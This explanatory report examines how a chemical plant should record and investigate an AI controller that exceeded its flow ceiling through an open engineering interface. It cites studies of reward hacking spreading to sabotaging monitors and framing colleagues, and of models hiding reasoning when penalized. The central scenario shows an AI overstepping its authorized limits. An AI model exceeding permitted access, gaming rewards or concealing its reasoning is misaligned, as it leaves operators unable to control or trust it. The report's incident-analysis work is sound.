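Evidence that cheating spreads to other kinds of misconduct is weaker. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They described the exploits to the models and prohibited their use, but the scoring still rewarded them. All four models learned to use the exploits under most training settings. This is the closest of these experiments to the reactor, because the models learned to break an explicit prohibition when doing so raised their score.

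Most of the models then became more likely to disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague in tests. One framed a colleague in 27% of trials. The largest model barely changed, and other kinds of misconduct stayed rare. When Golechha and colleagues instead taught the models about the exploits through training documents, a model from one run framed a colleague in 65% of trials, but two of the four models never learned to cheat. They conclude that the cheating was consistent but the wider misconduct varied.

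An earlier OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), supports the same conclusion. Two models trained to reward hack scored 0% on its main measure of misalignment but showed some other undesirable behaviour in tests of deception. Low scores may not rule out misalignment, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common fixes can hide it until a particular context triggers it.

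Correcting the scoring may not undo what a model has learned. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model against tests with three loopholes. The model took 164 training steps to begin exploiting them regularly. After the researchers switched to honest scoring, the share of solutions that cheated fell from 40% to 3%, but the model could still explain, when questioned, how to exploit the tests nearly as well as before. When they restored the loopholes after 80 steps of honest scoring, regular cheating returned in 22 steps.

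Beigi and colleagues also found that versions of the model that were better at reasoning about exploits gave more misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. Both tendencies rose during training, so this correlation is only modest evidence that one causes the other. The finding that cheating returned rapidly is more useful to plant operators. Engineers who close the open interface and retrain the AI should not assume that it would ignore the interface if someone reopened it.

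Simpler learning systems, which are more like many industrial controllers, have a related weakness. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes small agents whose score depended partly on keeping a set of artificial needs satisfied. In earlier work by the same team, agents that could reset those needs with little penalty learned to do so and stopped solving their task, even though solving it would have scored higher. The new study used a computer search to find a better scoring rule, but a penalty-free reset action still ruined the agents' learning.

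None of these experiments rewarded a system for breaking a rule while doing its job well, as the reactor's AI did. The models that cheated left the puzzle unsolved, whereas the extra water cooled the reactor. An AI that learns from such rescues might learn only a narrow, sensible lesson about cooling, or it might learn that limits are optional when the result is good. The experiments suggest that the broader lesson is possible, but they don't show how likely it is. Language models may also generalize differently from a controller that only sets flows and temperatures.

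Khalifa and colleagues found remedies that would suit a plant. When they deducted points for cheating, the share of cheating solutions on HumanEval fell from 38% to as low as 15%, and the model kept getting better at the real puzzles. Instructions that forbade tampering also reduced cheating, but the stricter version left the model unable to solve any puzzles. Removing the cheating examples before training worked best.

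Applying the deduction requires checking only whether the model altered a file, not whether its answer was correct. A plant could likewise withhold credit for any command above 100 without deciding whether the neighbouring unit had been in danger. But the plant can remove such commands from the training data only if it has marked them as departures. If it records only events that caused harm, the flow of 115 will go into the next round of training as a success.

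## What classifying an event as an incident should trigger

A plant can decide separately whether to apply each consequence of an incident. Suppose the reactor's shift supervisor and the plant's safety engineer disagree about whether the flow of 115 was an incident. The supervisor, who insists it was not, may mean that nobody should switch off the AI or discipline the technician who left the engineering interface open. The engineer, who insists it was, may mean that somebody should record the event and find out how the command reached the valve. The plant can satisfy both by recording and investigating the event without switching off the AI or disciplining the technician.

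| Consequence | What should decide it | In the reactor event |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Whether the AI exceeded its limits or caused harm | Yes |
| Investigation | Whether the plant already knows how it happened | Yes |
| Restricting the controller | What the AI could do next if nothing changes | Close the interface and keep the AI between 80 and 100 |
| Reporting outside the plant | Whether someone outside needs to act | Tell the vendor, but probably not a regulator |
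| Blame | Whether someone was reckless or hid what happened | Probably none |

Much of the argument over definitions is about the last three rows. People who want to count only harmful events as incidents seldom object to a log entry, but they do object to losing a useful controller or having to explain a good result to a regulator. People who want to count every unauthorized action mostly want the responses in the first two rows.

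Some consequences of classifying an event as an incident, such as restricting the AI, should not be automatic. If a plant had 105 unauthorized actions a year and suspended its AI for three days after each, the AI would be off for up to 315 days. Closing the interface might take an afternoon, and the AI could keep saving steam within its limits. The supervisor and the engineer may still disagree about whether to run the AI before anyone knows how it reached the valve. They can settle that by checking which other routes to the valve are open, without agreeing on whether the event was an incident.

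The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, sets deadlines for outside reports according to how it might have to respond. The deadline is one hour for events that may need immediate action, four hours for events that might lead the agency to partly activate its response plan, and eight hours for events that might need a special inspection within about a day (NRC 2000). By the same reasoning, the neighbouring unit's crew needs to hear about the lost cooling within minutes, while the vendor can wait a few days to hear about the interface.

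### How many cases to expect

A controller that makes a decision every five minutes, as Google's cooling AI did in 2018, makes about 105,000 decisions a year. If 0.1% of them are departures, the plant has about 105 cases a year to review. The 0.1% is an invented figure, and the true rate could be far lower, or far higher if the limits are badly set.

Event reporting at nuclear plants gives a rough idea of the work per case. *Rulemaking to Modify the Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors* (Travers, 2000) estimated that a plant spent 50 hours on each written report of the kind the NRC was about to stop requiring, and 1.5 hours on each telephone notice.

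| Share of decisions that are departures | Departures a year | Hours at 50 per case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 11 | 550 |
| 0.1% | 105 | 5,250 |
| 2% | 2,102 | 105,100 |

At 0.1%, full investigations would occupy about three people all year. At 2% they would occupy about 60, which no plant would pay for.

Grouping departures by cause reduces the work considerably. Suppose that 80 of the 105 departures came from one limit that was too narrow, 15 came from a faulty sensor, and the other ten each had a separate cause. The plant would have 12 causes to investigate, which would take 600 hours. Screening each departure for 1.5 hours would bring the total to about 760 hours, less than half of one person's working year.

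Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated AI incidents as an open problem. The nuclear guidelines that Travers submitted have a workable rule. A plant may put several failures in one report if they share a general cause or consequence and happened during a single activity within a reasonably short time, up to 60 days for a written report. A later failure with a different cause needs its own report, even if it involves the same component.

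Nobody knows the cause of a departure until someone has investigated it, but software can group departures provisionally by recorded details such as the limit exceeded, the channel used, the version of the AI and the neighbouring unit's load. An engineer would investigate the first departure in each group and a sample of the repeats. Without the neighbour's load as a criterion, a departure at full load could be grouped with 79 harmless ones at half load and never be investigated.

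Random sampling is good for finding common problems, but alone it would be a poor substitute because the cases that could ruin the neighbour's catalyst may be rare. An engineer who reads 20 of the 105 cases at random will almost certainly see a cause that was behind 80 of them, but if only one case happened at full load, the engineer has a 19% chance of seeing it.

An organisation can use a severity threshold to decide which cases to escalate. Gomez and colleagues describe the EU's thresholds for computer failures at financial firms, which include effects on more than 10% of users, a duration of over 24 hours and losses above €100,000. A plant could set a threshold of 10% of a neighbouring unit's cooling, and the reactor event would exceed it. Their own framework also has an outcome between escalating a case and discarding it, called an alert, for events that did little harm but revealed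 a wider weakness. The open interface would qualify as an alert.

They also suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate of harm where the harm is continuous. A similar test for departures would catch a jump from two a week to ten after a software update, even if each one looked trivial. It would be dangerous as the only test, though, because a plant that treated two departures a week as normal would have rules that allowed drift.

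### The 2000 cuts to nuclear reporting

Regulators tend to narrow broad reporting rules. The NRC's event reporting rules, in force since 1983, had changed little until the agency cut them back in 2000. It removed the requirement to report any condition outside a plant's design basis (the conditions and assumptions behind its design) because some of these reports had little bearing on safety. Plants no longer had to report routine starts of ventilation systems or most events discovered more than three years after they occurred. They also got 60 days instead of 30 to submit a written report.

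Travers expected about 270 fewer written reports and 180 fewer telephone notices a year across 104 reactors. The NRC estimated the saving at 132 hours per reactor each year, out of about 700. Nearly all of the saving would go to the companies, because the agency expected its own review work to stay about the same.

This is good evidence that a plant which reported all 105 departures to a regulator would soon face pressure to stop. It is weaker evidence that the dropped reports were useless, because the companies that had to file the reports dominated the debate. Of the 27 letters the NRC received about its proposal, 24 came from utilities, two from utility organizations and one from a state agency. The NRC could also review 17 years of broad reporting to see which kinds of reports had taught it little. A plant with a new AI has no such history, which is a reason to start with broad records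 and trim them later.

The oversight the NRC kept is at least as relevant to helpful departures as the reporting it dropped. The NRC still expected plants to record violations of their technical specifications in their own corrective action programmes, which it can audit, including violations they no longer had to report. It also kept the one-hour notice for authorized emergency departures.

The agency also kept written reports of very small radioactive releases, reasoning that such a release "would indicate a breakdown in the licensee's programs", regardless of its effect on people. The same reasoning supports recording the flow of 115.

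The NRC replaced the design-basis requirement with a narrower one for a single cause that could have disabled safety functions in two or more systems. In its example, a valve's stem had cracked three quarters of the way through because someone had installed an unsuitable material. The valve had not failed, but a similar valve in another system had a stem of the same material. The plant might have to report this, depending on whether the second stem would also have cracked before routine maintenance caught the problem.

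A chemical plant could apply the same test to its open interface. If the interface gives the AI access to only one flow setpoint, the plant can deal with it internally. The case deserves wider attention if the AI can also reach the feed valves and the neighbour's controls, because one weakness could then defeat several protections.

The NRC is again proposing to reduce reporting requirements in 2026. A proposal on licensing nuclear materials would drop some requirements and extend some deadlines, POWER Magazine reported in June. *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) describes a separate security proposal that would replace prescriptive rules with performance-based ones in areas that include event notifications. The agency's largest proposal, a licensing overhaul that gHale covered in September, is mainly about other things, and the list of main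 changes in the July announcement (NRC, 2026) does not mention event reporting.

### Punishment, wider limits and switched-off controllers

The consequences a plant attaches to a record affect what people put in it. A technician who expects to be disciplined for leaving the interface open has good reason to close it and say nothing. This matters less for the command itself, because the control system logs 115 whether or not anyone reports it. But the log doesn't show why the technician opened the interface, or how many others are open for the same reason.

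Automatic monitoring also misses incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Automatic monitoring in a control room may do better with numerical limits, which software can check exactly, and worse with breaches of procedure.

Punishment can make an AI's records less reliable too. Some language models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can read it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites research in which penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. If a plant retrained its AI not to mention plans to exceed the ceiling, the AI might still exceed it, and investigators would have lost their best clue. It would be safer to block the command without penalizing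 the reasoning.

Managers whose bonuses depend on the number of departures could also lower it without changing what the AI does. Widening the permitted range from 80–100 to 60–130 would remove the flow of 115 and most other departures from the record, but the neighbouring unit would be no safer. To guard against this, the plant could publish every change of limits beside the count and keep counting against the old limits for a year. It would be better to leave departures out of bonuses, since a high count may only mean that the limits are bad or the logging is good.

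A manager who has to explain every departure may switch the AI off. During the 2000 revision, one commenter told the NRC that plants had an incentive to disable safety systems because they had to report even false starts. The NRC refused to drop those reports because false starts are unplanned demands on the equipment and help the agency estimate its reliability. But it let plants make most of these reports by telephone within 60 days, and argued that the lighter burden would weaken any such incentive. Neither side gave figures for how often plants had disabled safety systems.

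The same compromise would suit an AI's harmless unauthorized actions. A 50-hour report and a suspension might give a manager reason to switch off a controller that saves steam every day, but an entry that takes a few minutes gives little reason to do so.

An organization can stop blaming people for an event and still penalize them for hiding or failing to report it. Under the NRC's 2000 enforcement plan, failing to give the one-hour notice of an emergency departure was itself a violation. A chemical plant could likewise discipline anyone who deleted a log or disguised a command, while treating an honestly reported open interface as a fault to fix. Penalizing people more for failing to report a mistake than for making it gives them a reason to report, though some companies called the NRC's penalties for missed notices too harsh.

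### What confidential reporting has shown

Aviation has been separating reports from punishment for longer than any other field. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

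The FAA then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names and other identifying details before sharing the findings. The FAA generally waives fines and suspensions for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, provided it involved no crime or accident and they have no recent violations on record.

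Pilots, controllers and mechanics have since sent in well over a million reports, and NASA uses them to issue alerts about hazards such as confusing charts and similar call signs. This shows that many people will report their own mistakes when an independent body protects them. Many of the reported events did no damage, so a register of harm would not have included them.

The reports don't measure how common a mistake is, because people choose whether to report. If reports of one error double, pilots may be making it twice as often, or a magazine article may have reminded them to write in. NASA warns against treating the number of reports as an error rate. The scheme's existence also doesn't prove that it made flying safer, since aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

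In 2001, Denmark gave air traffic controllers legal protection for what they reported and made reporting compulsory. The number of reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. A sudden decline in the quality of controllers' work is unlikely to explain such a large increase, but the figures do not separate the effect of the protection from that of the new duty to report.

The American scheme's waiver covers only unintentional violations, but an operator who exceeds a limit to prevent a trip usually does so on purpose. A plant that wants such actions reported would need to protect operators who deliberately exceed limits in good faith, at least until it has reviewed what they did. When an AI exceeds its authority, the people who need protection are those who set it up, most of whom will have made ordinary mistakes.

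### What investigators need from an AI

An investigation has to go beyond the log entry for 115. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents involving AI agents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from its task, tools and surroundings. "Cognitive errors" are failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly. They use the last term for visible behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as people do.

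In the reactor event, the training may have rewarded avoiding trips without accounting for the neighbour, which would be a system factor. The open interface is a contextual factor because it gave the AI more access than its job required. The AI may also not have received the neighbour's temperature, or may have given it too little weight. These possibilities call for different repairs, but the flow log would show the same number in each case.

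To tell them apart, investigators need three kinds of information:

- **Activity logs:** everything the AI received and produced, including any written reasoning, with times. For a controller that writes no reasoning, the nearest equivalent is a list of the actions it considered and the score it gave each.
- **System documentation and access:** the exact version of the AI, its settings, a history of changes to it, and a way to run that version again.
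- **Tool information:** what each interface let the AI do, how the AI gained access, and the state of the equipment before, during and after the command.

Investigators with the same version of the AI could replay the afternoon in a simulator with the interface closed and see whether it still requested 115. Written reasoning is less dependable because it does not always match how a model reached its answer, as Ezell and colleagues point out.

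Companies often delete the evidence too soon. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. A plant that takes 60 days to write its report could lose the record halfway through. The control system should therefore preserve the data as soon as it detects a departure, before anyone has decided how serious the case is.

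Vendors may resist handing over the rest because documentation and access to the model can be commercially sensitive, and because companies are unsure what liability they take on by sharing information about incidents. The plant can avoid a dispute after an incident by writing access for investigators into the purchase contract.

Ezell and colleagues define an incident by harm, but say investigators can also use their framework for hazards. Before looking for a flaw in how the AI decided to take a helpful but unauthorized action, investigators should also check whether its inputs ever included the ceiling of 100.

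### Three policies compared

A plant could adopt one of three policies. It could record only events that caused harm. It could treat every unauthorized action as an incident, investigate it fully, and report it externally. Or it could treat every harmful event as an incident, regardless of authorization, and put harmless unauthorized actions in a separate class. It would log and investigate every action in that class but report externally only those above a threshold.

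That threshold needs to cover danger and wider relevance. The plant might report a harmless departure if the same action would cause damage in more than 5% of similar upsets, if it affected anyone outside the plant, or if other plants may have the same weakness. In the earlier example, the flow of 115 would have ruined the neighbour's catalyst in about 10% of upsets, and other customers may have the same open interface, so that departure qualifies on two grounds.

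| Event | Harm only | Every departure | Separate class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI sets 115 and the neighbour is unharmed | No record | Full investigation and outside report | Logged, investigated and reported to the vendor |
| The AI sets 115 and the neighbour's catalyst is ruined | Incident | Full investigation and outside report | Incident, also marked as a departure |
| The AI sets a permitted 98, the neighbour's own pump fails, and its catalyst is ruined | Incident | No record | Incident |
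| The AI sets 115 while the neighbour is shut down, with no effect | No record | Full investigation and outside report | Logged, investigated and reported to the vendor because of the interface |

The harm-only policy classifies the first two events differently, although the AI did the same thing in both. Recording only departures from authorization omits the ruined catalyst in the third row, because the AI had permission. Using a separate class covers all four events. It also treats the last event much like the first, because other customers can learn just as much about the interface from an event that caused no harm.

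The policies also differ in workload. Suppose one of the year's 105 departures and one permitted action each cause damage. The harm-only policy requires two investigations, which take about 100 hours, and leaves 104 departures unexamined. The every-departure policy requires 5,250 hours and still leaves the permitted action uninvestigated. With a separate class and the grouping described earlier, the plant can screen all the departures and investigate 13 causes in about 810 hours.

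A fair objection is that the separate class gives managers too much discretion. They may decide that every awkward case falls below the threshold, and staff may come to treat the class as a formality. Requiring every departure to be reported to a regulator leaves less room for this. Sidhu and colleagues note that some researchers want mandatory reports of all AI incidents and near misses, partly because harms that look insignificant alone can become severe together.

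If plants reported every departure, 20 plants with 105 departures each would send a regulator about 2,100 reports a year, most of them about limits that someone had set too tightly. An annual summary of harmless departures, grouped by cause, would let the regulator see patterns with much less work. To limit its managers' discretion, a plant can have software log each departure and have someone who is not responsible for production decide which ones to report outside the plant. For each departure not reported outside, that person should record their name, the date and the reason, as the nuclear guidelines recommend for reporting decisions.

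The separate class is the best of the three policies for a new controller, when nobody knows which departures matter. Its advantage shrinks if the plant's software enforces every limit, because there would be few departures to classify. The plant's operators would still want to count the commands that the software refused.

### Closing the case

An investigation that produces only a report leaves the AI able to repeat the action. Before that happens, the plant should either close the path the command took or change the limit through management of change. Until then, the flow controller can reject any value above 100, whichever interface it comes from.

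Closing the path requires blocking every route to the setpoint, not just one interface. Engineers should try to write 115 through each route, with the valve isolated or in a simulator, and confirm that the system refuses it every time. They should repeat the test after software updates, since an update can remove a limit without anyone noticing. Retraining the AI not to use the interface is no substitute for closing the path, because trained-out behaviour can return quickly when the AI has the opportunity again.

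If the investigation suggests that 100 is too low, the plant can consider a higher ceiling. In the US, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA's) process safety rules require plants with large quantities of hazardous chemicals to have written procedures for such changes. Before making a change, the plant must consider the technical basis for it, its effect on safety and health, any changes to operating procedures, how long it will last, and who must authorize it. The plant must also inform and train affected workers before the change takes effect.

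The technical case for a ceiling of 115 depends on whether the neighbouring unit can manage at full load on 110 cubic metres an hour instead of 125. The affected workers include that unit's crew. The review may end with a conditional limit, such as 115 only while the neighbouring unit is shut down.

Some changes need more scrutiny than others. Nuclear plants may make some changes without asking the NRC first if they cause no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the July 2026 proposal would let plants use calculated probabilities of core damage and large releases to help show this, alongside safety margins and layers of defence. A chemical plant could use a similar calculation to send small changes to a site engineer and larger ones to a full review. The calculation would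 be reliable only if the plant had accurate figures for how the neighbour behaves at full load.

Raising the limit does not repair the interface that let the AI exceed it, so the plant has to deal with that open path even if the reviewers decide that the AI's chosen flow was right. If 100 turns out to be the correct limit and every route now enforces it, the plant can close the case without changing the limit. If the AI gets past the limit again after that, the repair has failed and the plant should reopen the case, even if the second event turns out well.
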